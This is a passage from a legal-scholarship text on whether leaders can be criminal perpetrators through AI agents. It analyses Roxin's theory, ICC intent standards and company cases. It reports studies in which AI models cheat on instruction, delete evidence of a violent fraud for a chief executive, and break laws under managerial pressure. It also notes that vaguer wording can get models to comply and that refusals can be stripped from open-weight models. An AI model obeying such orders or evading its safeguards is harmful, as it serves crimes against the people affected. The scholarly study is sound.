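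In Case C, the software company has no guilty employee and gained nothing from the break-in, so existing law on hacking does not cover the company. Slabe's offence fits the facts almost exactly. The company developed the agent and used it internally. It would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable, which would be difficult because it told the agent the network was closed without checking the connection. The offence might still not cover the theft of one firm's customer records, depending on how serious the harm must be.

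## Whether the theory can apply to lawful companies

Most organizations that use AI agents are ordinary businesses, like the lender in Case B. Roxin thinks the head of such a business cannot commit crimes through it the way a camp commandant commits murder through a camp, because a lawful company is not detached from the law. Germany's highest criminal judges disagree and have treated company bosses as perpetrators through an organization since the 1990s. Both sides were arguing about human employees, and several of their arguments change when AI agents do the employees' work.

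### The boss as the fraudster

The Federal Court of Justice's 1994 remark that the theory could also cover business enterprises was deliberate. Armin Nack, one of the judges in the border case, later explained that the court had wanted a definition that also covered crimes set in motion by a company boss, which he considered the most important group in practice. Rotsch's *Der ökonomische Täterbegriff* (2007) quotes his account at length.

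In Nack's example, a company is running out of money and keeps ordering goods it cannot pay for. The boss leaves the ordering to his employees. Some of them act in good faith, while others have been putting off unpaid suppliers for weeks and know the company cannot pay. Courts had long convicted the boss as an indirect perpetrator without much discussion. Nack wrote that the boss was simply the fraudster, and thought it wrong to let his role depend on what each employee knew, which a court could not establish anyway. The 1994 formula does not mention replaceability because it did not suit this case. The boss of a small firm needs the few people who know the business and cannot replace them at will.

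The court soon applied the idea to companies. In a case from the late 1990s about a company's orders, it held that the fraud conviction did not depend on whether the people placing the orders had acted in good faith. In June 2000 it ruled on the case of a lawyer who had agreed to pay a public official for finding people's addresses. He gave his staff a general instruction, and they then commissioned the official without his involvement. The judges criticized the trial court for not considering whether the lawyer had committed bribery through his staff. They added that it might not matter whether the staff knew the man held public office.

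In 2003 the court used the theory against people who had raised money from investors by fraud. It held that a person in the background has control if he can decisively influence the crime through conditions that the organization's structure creates. The following year it extended the idea to a group of companies. Bremer Vulkan, a shipbuilding group, had pooled its subsidiaries' cash in a central system and later collapsed. Rotsch's *Untreue durch Vorstandsmitglieder einer AG zum Nachteil einer abhängigen GmbH* (2008) reprints the court's official summary, under which the parent company's directors can owe a duty to protect a subsidiary's assets. The judges ordered a new trial and said that if the directors had knowingly endangered the subsidiaries' survival, control over an organization would be an obvious basis for convicting them.

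Rotsch regards this as a new form of perpetration that no scholar had proposed, under which whoever organizes the business is the perpetrator. He thinks it appeals mainly because it spares judges from having to justify the result. Roxin complained that some of these decisions almost make a businessman answerable for everything that happens in his company, even if he knows about it only in the most general way. The court has not changed course, and Kretschmer (2020) describes it as applying the theory to white-collar crime as well as to crimes by officials and organized criminals.

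Roxin's complaint is fair about the wording but less so about the facts of these cases. The boss of a failing company knows it cannot pay, and the lawyer had made the arrangement with the official himself, so each man knew what made his employees' work criminal. The decisions do not show that a court would convict a boss who set up a business process but did not know his staff used it to break the law.

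### Why Roxin keeps companies out

Roxin argues that if the boss of a private company tells a subordinate to commit a crime, the law expects the subordinate to refuse. The boss therefore cannot count on obedience, and if the subordinate obeys, the boss has only instigated the crime.

In his 2006 lecture Roxin went further and said that companies usually lack three of his four conditions, all except command. They are not detached from the law unless they set out from the start to commit crimes. They have no supply of people willing to take over a criminal task. Their employees are also not especially ready to act, because someone who commits an economic or environmental crime for an employer risks both prosecution and dismissal.

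Roxin replies that employees ought to refuse illegal orders, which nobody disputes, and that they often will. He offers little evidence for the second claim beyond an appeal to experience, and the German court's cases include many employees who followed such orders. A court also cannot infer that people will refuse just because they have a duty to, since some East German guards killed refugees despite their duty not to.

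Roxin accepts that executives who propose, encourage or merely tolerate crimes in their companies deserve punishment as perpetrators. He would base this on a duty to keep the company's activities lawful, though he left the details for another lecture. His model is section 357 of the German Criminal Code, under which a public official who induces subordinates to commit an unlawful act in office, or lets it happen, faces the penalty for that act. He also points to Article 13 of a draft code for protecting the European Union's finances, which would make the head of a business liable for an offence committed on its behalf by someone under his authority if he ordered it, knew of it, let it happen or failed to carry out the necessary checks.

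### Two Spanish answers

Francisco Muñoz Conde, a Spanish professor who calls Roxin his teacher, also excludes lawful companies from the theory, but not because they are lawful. In *Dominio de la voluntad en virtud de aparatos de poder organizados*, he doubts that East Germany's border regime was detached from the law, since the border legislation was part of the country's law and a state can break treaties it has signed without becoming a criminal organization. He argues that if the theory still applied to East Germany, companies cannot be excluded for lacking that detachment.

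He relies on the other conditions instead. Employees are harder to replace than soldiers, and many of them are not guilty, because they do not know what they are helping to do or because the offence applies only to people in a certain position. In American pollution cases, he notes, prosecutors may give a foreman immunity in return for testifying against the managers. Where the employee acted by mistake, no theory of organizations is needed, and the executives who decided on the crime are indirect perpetrators under the old rules. If they decided by a board vote, they are joint indirect perpetrators.

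Where the employee knew, Muñoz Conde would treat the executive and the employee as co-perpetrators. Roxin objects that people who give and follow orders do not decide together. Muñoz Conde answers that committing a company's crime is often no more than carrying out a boardroom decision. Directors who vote to keep a dangerous product on sale have shaped the crime so fully that it should not matter that they took no part afterwards. His argument describes boardrooms well, but it stretches co-perpetration to include an employee whom nobody consulted.

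Faraldo Cabana (2008), in *Posibilidades de aplicación de la autoría mediata con aparatos organizados de poder*, reaches a similar result by nearly opposite reasoning. She rejects the objections that Muñoz Conde finds decisive. She argues that a leader needs only enough willing people at the time of the order, not an unlimited supply, and that even an expert accountant can be replaced. She adds that most companies are hierarchies and that Spanish labour law obliges employees to follow their employer's instructions. In her view, their freedom to resign makes no difference, because members of some criminal organizations can leave too.

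She thinks the requirement of detachment from the law is the only obstacle to applying the theory to companies, and that it excludes most but not all of them. A company's leaders can be perpetrators through the organization if crime is its only or main business and its lawful trade is a cover, but not if it does lawful business and sometimes commits crimes in its own interest, even if management encouraged them. She thinks Roxin's later view, that an organization need only be detached from the law in the field of its crimes, weakens the requirement too much.

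Executives of lawful companies would then be held responsible under other rules. An executive who gives a food-production manager false information about ingredients, so that the manager unknowingly adulterates the product, is an indirect perpetrator, because the executive uses the manager's mistake to commit the offence. Article 31 of the Spanish Criminal Code covers offences that only someone in a particular position can commit, such as evading a tax that the company owes. It allows a court to convict the company's administrator as the perpetrator even though the company is the taxpayer. An accountant who falsified the books on the administrator's instructions would be an accessory.

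### Replacing the employees

Roxin's reasons for expecting employees to refuse do not fit AI agents. Nobody can prosecute an agent, and an agent has no job to lose. The law also places no duties on it, so a court cannot expect it to refuse as a matter of law. A court could say that the developer should have trained it to refuse, but that duty would be the developer's, and the training may not have worked.

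Whether the theory excludes lawful companies then depends on the purpose of the detachment condition. Roxin justified the condition by the leader's need to be certain that subordinates will obey. If that is its only purpose, a court dealing with AI agents should ask how the agents behave when a task requires something unlawful. The company's licence would matter only if it made the agents less likely to obey.

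In lawful surroundings, the people who remain could still reduce the leader's control. An employee may read a letter and report it, or the company that supplies the model may cut off the service. But in a company, as in the minister's department, this protection weakens when fewer people see the work.

Faraldo Cabana gives the condition a second purpose, separating organized crime from ordinary business. If this purpose is decisive, the theory cannot apply to a lawful company, however reliably its agents obey. There is a good reason for such a limit, since without it judges might convict every boss of whatever happens in the business, as Roxin feared. With human employees, the limit makes little difference in Germany, where instigators face the same penalty as perpetrators. With AI agents, there may be no human whom the executive instigated, so prosecutors would have to rely on the view that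 the agents are the executive's tools.

Roxin's own reasoning favours asking about obedience. He derived the condition from the certainty of the result, not from a company's legal form or main business. The International Criminal Court does not require the condition. Lanza, in *Indirect Perpetration and Organisationsherrschaft*, finds that the Court's version of the theory differs significantly from Roxin's, and defends it as the best reading of the Statute. An executive whose company took part in war crimes could therefore be charged under that version, although the Court has no jurisdiction over ordinary fraud.

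The wording of the criminal codes remains an obstacle under either view. Faraldo Cabana argues that the Spanish code's phrase for acting through "another" can only mean another person, not an organization. In Germany, the court's formula about conditions that set off regular processes seems to fit software, but Teichmann's objection that a machine is not "another" applies too. The German company cases would thus be most useful to prosecutors where some employees still stand between the boss and the agents. If a technician set up the agents on the boss's instructions, Nack's argument would allow a court to convict the boss without deciding what the technician knew.

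### The director and the forged court orders

If detachment matters only because it makes obedience likely, the lender's licence does not protect the director in Case B, because the agents forge letters week after week and no employee is in a position to object. A prosecutor would still have to connect the director with the fraud, since the director asked for money, not forged court orders.

Faraldo Cabana would not apply Roxin's theory to a business like this one, but her account of company policy is still useful. She treats an executive who intentionally creates a criminal policy like one who gives a criminal order. Her example is a boss who only hints that profit comes first and the means do not matter. The director's instruction to meet the target "by whatever means work" is very close to that hint. But she has in mind an executive who wants or at least accepts the crimes, and a director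 who never thought about deception has not intentionally created such a policy.

If only criminal organizations meet the detachment requirement, the director is not a perpetrator through an organization, because lending money and collecting debts is lawful business. That could change if the agents' invented fees came to bring in most of the lender's income, since Faraldo Cabana also counts a company as criminal if crime becomes its main activity after it is founded. Judges would then have to decide how much of the income must come from fraud, and she gives no figure. The director's role in the same forged letter would also depend on how much the lender earned from lawful business, which would be odd.

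Under the German court's approach, the closest precedent is the case of the lawyer who left his staff to deal with the official. Like the director, the lawyer gave a general instruction and arranged for the work to go on cheaply without him. But he had made the corrupt arrangement himself, while the director may know nothing of the letters. If the director had learned of them from the weekly figures or a borrower's complaint, a court could more easily follow that precedent, provided it accepted software or a remaining employee as the intermediary.

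Muñoz Conde's solution would help if the lender's whole board had approved the forged letters, because its members would be co-perpetrators with one another regardless of the agents' status. It would not help against a director who set the target alone, because an AI agent cannot be a co-perpetrator.

Roxin's preferred solution fits the director's conduct best, because the draft European rule expressly covers the head of a business who fails to make the necessary checks. However, like the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, the rule applies only if a person has committed an offence, so a legislature would first have to extend it to systems that a business runs.

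## Whether AI agents obey and replace one another as the theory assumes

Roxin's theory predicts that subordinates will carry out a criminal order almost automatically and that if one refuses, another will do it. If AI agents often refuse and are not replaced, a leader does not control a crime through them in Roxin's sense, even if a court accepts that an organization can consist of software. Researchers have given AI models improper orders and counted how often they obey.

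### Policemen who were free to refuse

The best-known evidence about human subordinates comes from Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992). It follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, just under 500 mostly middle-aged Germans in occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to kill most of the Jews in the village of Józefów. Before the shooting he told the older men that anyone who did not feel up to the task could step out. About a dozen did, and Trapp gave them other duties. Other members of the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day, most of them women, children and old people.

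More men dropped out less openly, by hiding or by asking for release after the first killings. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting and that the rest carried on. A month later, at Łomazy, auxiliaries the SS had recruited in the occupied Soviet territories did much of the shooting, so fewer policemen had to choose whether to shoot.

The massacre fits Roxin's account closely, because the men could refuse and their refusals did not stop it. Browning relied mainly on statements that former policemen gave to West German investigators in the 1960s. They had reason to exaggerate their reluctance, so the true share of refusals may be lower. But they had no reason to invent Trapp's offer, because it contradicted their defence that they had no choice.

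The refusals were also few and scattered. If the whole battalion had refused, Trapp's superiors would have had to find another unit.

### Dishonest orders to people and to machines

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and AI models the same dishonest instructions. They used a standard test of cheating, in which a participant sees ten rolls of a die and reports the numbers. Each report pays one to six cents, depending on the number, so participants can earn more by lying.

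In the main comparison, 390 people wrote instructions for someone or something else to report on their behalf. The researchers paid another 975 people for following the instructions, and gave the same task to four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions called for reporting a six every time, Llama obeyed in 79 per cent of cases and the other three models in 98 per cent. In a second experiment, 869 people and the same four models received instructions about how much of their earnings to declare for a tax that went to the Red Cross.

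Across both tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die task and about 60 per cent in the tax task.

The human figure is well below the 80 per cent at Józefów, although the order there was far worse. The people in the experiment were strangers online who could lose a few cents by refusing. The policemen were at war, among comrades and under a commander, which is the kind of pressure Roxin's condition of readiness to act describes. The experiment therefore shows that the models obeyed more often than isolated strangers, but not that they obey more often than members of a criminal organization.

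Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. They added a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting it, either in the standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in the die task with any of these additions, but the three newer models mostly stopped only when the ban came at the end of the user's message. In a ministry or a company, the people who could automate such a ban work for the leader, who may not want it.

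Two further studies, with 597 and 801 participants, examined the people giving the instructions. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When a simple program reported for them and they could only set a dial between accuracy and profit, about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The research thus found more dishonesty both in giving instructions and in carrying them out.

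Misreporting a die roll in an experiment is not a crime, and participants could earn at most 60 cents from it. All the participants were American, and no agents worked in teams. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models will do.

### An order to destroy evidence

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested how AI agents respond to a plainly criminal order. In the scenario, an agent monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and can delete them. One employee finds evidence of fraud and goes to confront the chief executive in the basement. He then writes to a colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee permanently, and asks it to delete everything the man wrote that day.

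In January 2026 Rivasseau put this scenario ten times to each of sixteen models. Seven, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Grok 3, deleted the messages every time. Twelve, including those seven, did so in at least half of the runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried in all ten runs to alert people in the building. The models that obeyed rarely misunderstood the order. In 85 of the 105 runs that ended in deletion, the model had first reasoned openly about the fraud or violence it was covering up.

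The scenario pushed the models towards obedience. Rivasseau instructed them to protect the firm's profits and told them that deleting messages could shield the firm from criminal liability. But the four models that always refused may have recognized a test, since he had adapted the scenario from a published experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When he added a question about whether it was a test, Claude Sonnet 4 always answered that it was, but the question itself may have revealed this. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these four would treat the same order in a real firm.

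Small changes in wording strongly affected whether the models obeyed in his preliminary trials. GPT-4.1 refused when the chief executive mentioned murder outright. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes obeyed when the evidence of harm was weaker, such as when the employee's message no longer said that he was bleeding. A leader whose order is refused may therefore get an agent to comply by describing the same crime more vaguely. This would be less likely to work on a human subordinate who already knew the facts.

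### Pressure from managers

Leaders more often press their subordinates to ignore a rule than order an outright crime. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the models' instructions stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine, eleven of the twelve chose a certified supplier at least 96 per cent of the time. Across all the basic versions of the test, which varied the wording and the fine, the rate ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, depending on the model.

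Compliance often fell sharply when someone in the company wanted something else. When a manager left the choice of supplier open, several models never chose a certified one in some versions of the test. A deadline had the strongest effect. With a small fine and a neutral description of the regulation, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time once an employee said the order was urgent. This is weaker evidence of lawbreaking than it appears, because the neutral description was not phrased as a command. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash, averaged over nine kinds of pressure.

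Newer models were much better at resisting pressure to break the law in a hiring test. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had eighteen models pick 25 interview questions from a list of 200, 50 of them unlawful under American employment law, so random picks would be 25 per cent unlawful on average. Without pressure from the employer, no model exceeded 6.6 per cent. When a memo said that the company's insurer required candidates without pre-existing medical conditions, the share rose to 41.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 28.6 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, but was 2.9 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. Models from Anthropic and Mistral showed the same general tendency. Human resources staff who took the test also chose more unlawful questions under pressure, though several models did much worse than the staff.

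The improvement may not carry over to other kinds of order. Employment discrimination is a familiar subject that developers have an obvious reason to train models on. The minister's order in Case A is more like the requests in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). ChatGPT complied with eight of the eighteen requests for disinformation and censorship, its lowest rate in any category. In one answer it declined to help suppress political dissidents and then described how a surveillance system would identify protest organizers. Eighteen requests are too few for a reliable rate, and describing such a system is very different from running one.

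### Copies that refuse together

Rivasseau's results give a rough idea of how often copies of one model refuse together. The sixteen models he tested refused in 55 of 160 runs, or about 34 per cent. Four of them refused in all ten of their runs. If every run had an independent chance of refusal of about 34 per cent, ten refusals in a row would occur about once in 40,000 sets of ten runs.

Eleven of the sixteen models either always obeyed or always refused, so replacing one copy of such a model with another makes no difference. Replacement helps a leader only when the model sometimes obeys and sometimes refuses. Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 each refused in half of the runs, and a coordinating agent that keeps trying new copies of a model like that will almost always succeed. However, the ten runs used an identical prompt, and agents in a real organization would see different records and probably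 differ more.

The same uniformity can also help the leader, because thousands of copies of a model that always obeys may not include even one that refuses. In Trapp's battalion, a dozen men stepped out, and in other circumstances one of them might have warned the village.

A leader whose model refuses can switch to another. GPT-5.2 refused Rivasseau's order every time, but OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 obeyed every time, so a leader might not have to change supplier. A supplier can withdraw an old model or cut off a customer, but not if the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be downloaded, because a ministry can then run a copy on its own computers.

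Military tests suggest that such a switch can matter a great deal. *WARBENCH* (2026) reports that all the closed models, which customers can use only through the supplier, refused scenarios connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model with downloadable weights, refused only 2.9 per cent of scenarios overall. According to *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), some public models refused up to 98.2 per cent of military queries, but researchers could remove many refusals from a model with downloadable weights without much loss of its other abilities.

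*WARBENCH* found no connection between how often models refused and how well their decisions complied with the law of war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every model attacked civilian objects in simulated conflicts, though at very different rates. A leader's choice of model therefore affects how much unlawful conduct to expect, even if the leader orders none.

Switching models resembles what the Peruvian judges called positive replaceability, which means choosing suitable people beforehand. Those people may still refuse at the scene. A leader can reduce this risk with AI agents by giving a model the order in a trial run, since most models in Rivasseau's test acted the same way each time. People may also want to choose agents by their past behavior. When Köbis and colleagues let participants select an agent by its past reports, the participants preferred dishonest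 agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

The case for control is weaker while staff are still searching for a model that obeys. A minister whose staff try three models and rewrite the order five times is closer to an instigator, who has to overcome resistance, than to Roxin's leader. Once the staff have installed an obedient model, later orders need none of this effort, and the minister is then in the position of Roxin's leader.

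### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should require AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the person they work for, holding back only if that person might get into trouble.

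O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier given that order would have a duty to disobey it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and that the chance they will refuse protects everyone else. AI henchmen would remove this protection, because they do not fear prison and have no reason to testify against their superior in return for a lighter sentence.

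O'Keefe and colleagues fear henchmen because an order to them is nearly certain to succeed, which is also why Roxin would call the president a perpetrator. Law-following agents would remove that certainty. If every copy refused to invent evidence in Case A, the minister would be guilty of an attempt at most, and would have to turn to human staff to go further. Copies that refuse together weaken a criminal organization, which O'Keefe and colleagues see as an advantage because one well-trained model could block an order throughout a department.

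To achieve this, they propose that officials test agents before a government uses them in sensitive roles, and bar those that do not reliably follow the law. They doubt that liability after the event is enough, because officials often have immunity and agents may hide what they did. They also list possible duties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents, including liability for knowingly using an agent that is not law-following.

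The proposal would place legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines its legal basis and technical limits. The proposal would affect the dispute about lawful companies, because the law would expect an agent to refuse a criminal order, as it expects an employee to. Agents might still obey such orders, as employees often do.

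O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many customers would prefer henchmen, because each legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to someone willing to break the law. A minister planning mass detentions would have a strong reason to avoid law-following agents, and may belong to the government that tests whether agents follow the law. Even an honest government would have trouble running these tests if models behave well only when they recognize a test. Instructions to obey the law reduced violations in the procurement and hiring experiments but did not end them.

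Law-following agents could also serve a regime that legalizes its crimes. Under Roxin's theory, a later court can disregard such a statute, but an AI agent has to decide at the time. If it treats the current statute as final, it would carry out a detention order that the statute permits. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, which suggests that some already defer too much to rule-makers. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should follow the law because it is legitimate in a republic with elections and independent courts, so their argument is weakest where the legislature authorizes the crime.

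### Proving obedience in a particular case

The experiments support the claim that AI agents obey almost automatically for particular models, but not as a general rule. The seven models that deleted evidence every time obeyed at least as reliably as Browning's policemen, though the scenario was fictional. The evidence against extending the theory to AI agents is strongest for models whose copies all refuse, because the leader gains nothing by starting more of them. The results on hiring suggest that such refusals are becoming more common in some areas.

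Prosecutors would therefore have to prove how the minister's own agents behaved under the minister's own instructions. They could do this more directly than with soldiers. Investigators who seize the model and the instructions can repeat the order a thousand times and count the refusals, which is impossible with a unit like Trapp's battalion at Józefów. They would need the exact version of the model, which is easier to obtain from a ministry's own computers than from a supplier that has since replaced it.

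The agents' work records may also show what happened after an agent refused a task. If 40 agents out of 10,000 declined to write a false statement and others finished the files within minutes, the facts fit Roxin's condition of replaceability well. If all the agents refused until a technician removed the model's safeguards, the prosecution could rely on the theory only for files written after that, and the technician would be an accessory if he knew what the change was for.

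In Case B, proof that the agents readily forge letters would not be enough, because the director never ordered a forgery. The procurement experiment suggests that agents under pressure may break a legal rule without being told to, so their readiness to forge is weak evidence of what the director wanted.

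## What a leader must know and intend when AI agents choose the means

The director in Case B could be sure that the agents would pursue the collection target without knowing that they were forging court orders. Whatever theory a prosecutor uses to treat the director as a perpetrator, the court must also find the mental element of fraud, which an AI agent cannot supply. Legal systems differ on how much a leader must have foreseen. Judges at the International Criminal Court require near-certainty that the crime will happen, while German judges can convict a person who foresaw that it might happen and accepted that possibility.

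### Intent at the International Criminal Court

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the general rule of intent and knowledge, with separate tests for conduct, circumstances and results. A person must mean to do what he does, and must be aware of the circumstances that make it a crime, such as the fact that an enemy soldier has surrendered. He intends a result, such as a death, if he means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

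A leader can intend a result without wanting it. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on his cargo. He may be sorry about the passengers, but he knows they will die, so he kills them intentionally.

The Court's judges disagreed at first about whether awareness of a mere risk was also enough. In 2007 the pre-trial judges in the Lubanga case thought it could be, reading Article 30 to include conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*), in which a person foresees that a harm may happen and accepts it. *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009) recounts that the same chamber avoided the concept a year later in the Katanga case. The pre-trial judges in the Bemba case rejected it in 2009.

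The Lubanga appeal settled, for the time being, how certain a person must be that a result will occur. The International Criminal Court (2014) noted that Article 30 uses the word "will", not "may" or "could". Since nobody can be absolutely certain about the future, the appeals judges required virtual certainty. They also criticized the trial judges for using the word "risk", which lawyers associate with conditional intent and recklessness. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, cites a stricter formula from the Katanga trial, under which the person must find it nearly impossible to foresee that the result will not occur.

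This standard is strict, but it does not require the leader to have a criminal goal. Lubanga and his associates planned to build an army that could control the Ituri region, and some of their aims may have been lawful. The appeals judges upheld his conviction because, in the conditions in Ituri at the time, carrying out the plan was virtually certain to involve recruiting children under fifteen and using them in the fighting. A leader who gives AI agents a lawful goal is in a similar position if he knows they can hardly reach it without committing crimes.

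### Laws that punish accepting a risk

In Germany, conditional intent is enough for most intentional crimes, including murder. A person who recognizes a danger but seriously trusts that nothing will happen is only negligent. The difference can be very hard to prove. In 2016 two men raced their cars through the centre of Berlin, and one of them ran a red light and killed the driver of another car. The Federal Court of Justice quashed the first murder verdicts in 2018, because the trial judges had found that the man who caused the crash accepted a death only once he could no longer avoid it. After a second trial, the Federal Court upheld his murder conviction in 2020.

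English law on murder is closer to that of the International Criminal Court. A jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if he knew it was virtually certain. The Canadian Bar Association's *Translating intent and the concept of desire in international criminal law* notes that English judges have preferred to treat such knowledge as evidence of intent rather than part of its definition. For many lesser crimes, English law requires only recklessness.

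The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before. Under pressure for results, he deploys it in a city, and it destroys a school. He could be guilty as a perpetrator under the tribunal's approach. Article 30 would require proof that he was virtually certain such a strike would happen, and a record of earlier mistakes would probably not be enough to prove that.

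The definitions of war crimes add a further difficulty. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, which do not distinguish between military and civilian targets. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects autonomous weapons to cause such attacks more often than deliberate attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attacks as a separate crime, and judges have treated them as attacks directed against civilians, including in the Ntaganda case. Bo objects that this crime was written for someone who aims at civilians, whereas a person who fires without distinguishing usually risks civilians' lives without aiming at them.

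The obvious remedy would be to read conditional intent back into Article 30. Greipl thinks this would stop defendants from using the unpredictability of their systems as a defense. It would also push the people who build and use such systems to agree on how predictable they must be. But the lower standard would apply to every defendant at the Court, not only those who used AI, and it would be hard to reconcile with the strict interpretation that Article 22 requires.

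Even the lower standard would often not be met, because an operator who never notices a risk cannot accept it. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021) summarizes an earlier article in which Bo argues for including conditional intent and recklessness. She concedes in that article that neither would be met in most situations where people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what the people notice.

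Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a source who told the magazine *+972* of spending about twenty seconds on each target marked by Lavender, an Israeli AI system used in the war in Gaza, before authorizing a bombing. Someone working at that speed may hardly think about the chance that a particular target is a civilian. The superior who introduced the routine had time to consider how often it would go wrong, so the superior is a better candidate for conditional intent than the person who approved the strike.

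### Wanting the crime without knowing how it will happen

Greipl examines people who use a learning system to commit a crime on purpose, whereas most writing about AI and war crimes concerns systems that do something their users did not want. In one of her scenarios, a soldier who wants to kill a wounded enemy activates a weapon that learned its behaviour from data, and the enemy dies.

National law would normally treat this as an intentional killing even if the soldier thought the weapon would probably fail, because someone who wants a result can intend it without being confident of achieving it. Most scholars read Article 30 the same way. A minority reads "intent and knowledge" to require that the soldier also knew the death would follow. On that reading, he could escape liability because the weapon may behave unpredictably on a battlefield that differs from the conditions in which it was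 trained.

The minority's reading is hard to accept because it would also acquit a sniper who hits his target after firing from so far away that he expected to miss. Greipl's scenario shows a weakness in that reading more than a problem with AI.

She also argues that the soldier need only foresee the essential course of events, not understand in detail how the weapon works, just as someone can boil water without understanding the kettle. So the minister in Case A need not know which travel records the agents will invent. Greipl doubts that users can often predict what a learning system will do on a battlefield. But in office work such as the minister's, staff can give the agents the same order hundreds of times and count how often each result occurs, so the minister may know very well what the agents will do without being able to explain why.

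In her other scenario, the weapon kills a different wounded soldier, whom the user had not wanted to harm. English law transfers the intent to the actual victim, so the user is guilty of murder. The prevailing German view is that he has attempted to kill one man and negligently killed the other. The Rome Statute has no rule on this, and Greipl thinks that the German approach fits its emphasis on intent better. Because the Statute does not generally punish negligence, the Court could then convict the user only of the attempt, and nobody would be held criminally responsible for the death.

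This problem disappears when the user does not care who the victim is. The minister in Case A ordered files against members of a minority and left the choice of names to the agents, so never having heard of a particular prisoner is no defence. The case would be harder to decide if the agents had confused two records and detained someone from outside the minority.

### A thousand agents with a 1 per cent chance each

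Suppose a general sends 1,000 AI agents, each flying an armed drone, to attack enemy positions. He does not want them to commit crimes. But he knows from tests that each agent has a 1 per cent chance of killing a surrendered soldier, which is a war crime if a person does it intentionally.

The general should expect about ten such killings (1,000 × 0.01). If the agents act independently, the chance that none of them kills a surrendered soldier is about one in 23,000 (0.99^1,000), and the chance of between four and sixteen killings is about 96 per cent. Yet the general can be 99 per cent sure that any particular drone will not kill a surrendered soldier.

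The calculation changes if the agents are copies that share a flaw and meet the same conditions. In the extreme case, either all of them kill a surrendered soldier or none does. The expected number of offences is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of a thousand. Real fleets would fall between this extreme and fully independent errors, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the general knew both how often each agent erred and how far the agents' errors were linked.

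| What the law requires | One agent | 1,000 independent agents | 1,000 agents that all act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the killing | No | No | No |
| Virtual certainty | No | Yes for some killings; disputed for each one | No |
| Conditional intent | Probably not, if he trusts that nothing will happen | Probably yes | Uncertain |
| Recklessness | Perhaps, if he had no good reason to take the risk | Yes, unless the risk was justified | Yes, unless the risk was justified |

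Conditional intent is fairly easy to apply to independent agents. A general who sends out one drone can honestly trust that it will not kill anyone wrongfully. If he sends out a thousand and expects ten wrongful killings, he can no longer honestly trust this, and he seems to accept those deaths.

Virtual certainty is harder to prove. The defence would argue that each killing is a separate crime, and that the general thought each one very unlikely. Prosecutors could answer with Lubanga's appeal, in which the judges asked whether the plan was virtually certain to lead to the recruitment of children, not whether Lubanga foresaw the recruitment of a particular child. They could also compare the general to a man who poisons ten of the thousand bottles on a supermarket's shelves. Each bottle has only a 1 per cent chance of being poisoned, but nobody would doubt that the man intends to kill.

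The poisoner, however, has no lawful purpose. A carmaker that sells a million cars is also virtually certain that some will kill people, but its managers are not murderers, because the law permits the risk of driving as long as everyone follows the safety rules. Whether the law permits the general's risk would depend on factors such as whether human pilots make fewer mistakes and whether engineers could have fixed the flaw. A court would therefore have to judge whether the risk was reasonable, even though the standard is supposed to be about certainty.

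An employer with a thousand human clerks, each with a 1 per cent chance of committing fraud, can also expect about ten of them to do so. That does not make the employer guilty of fraud, largely because each dishonest clerk chooses freely and is responsible for that choice. The law cannot hold AI agents responsible for their decisions, so a leader who uses them loses this protection, and the leader's knowledge of their error rate matters much more.

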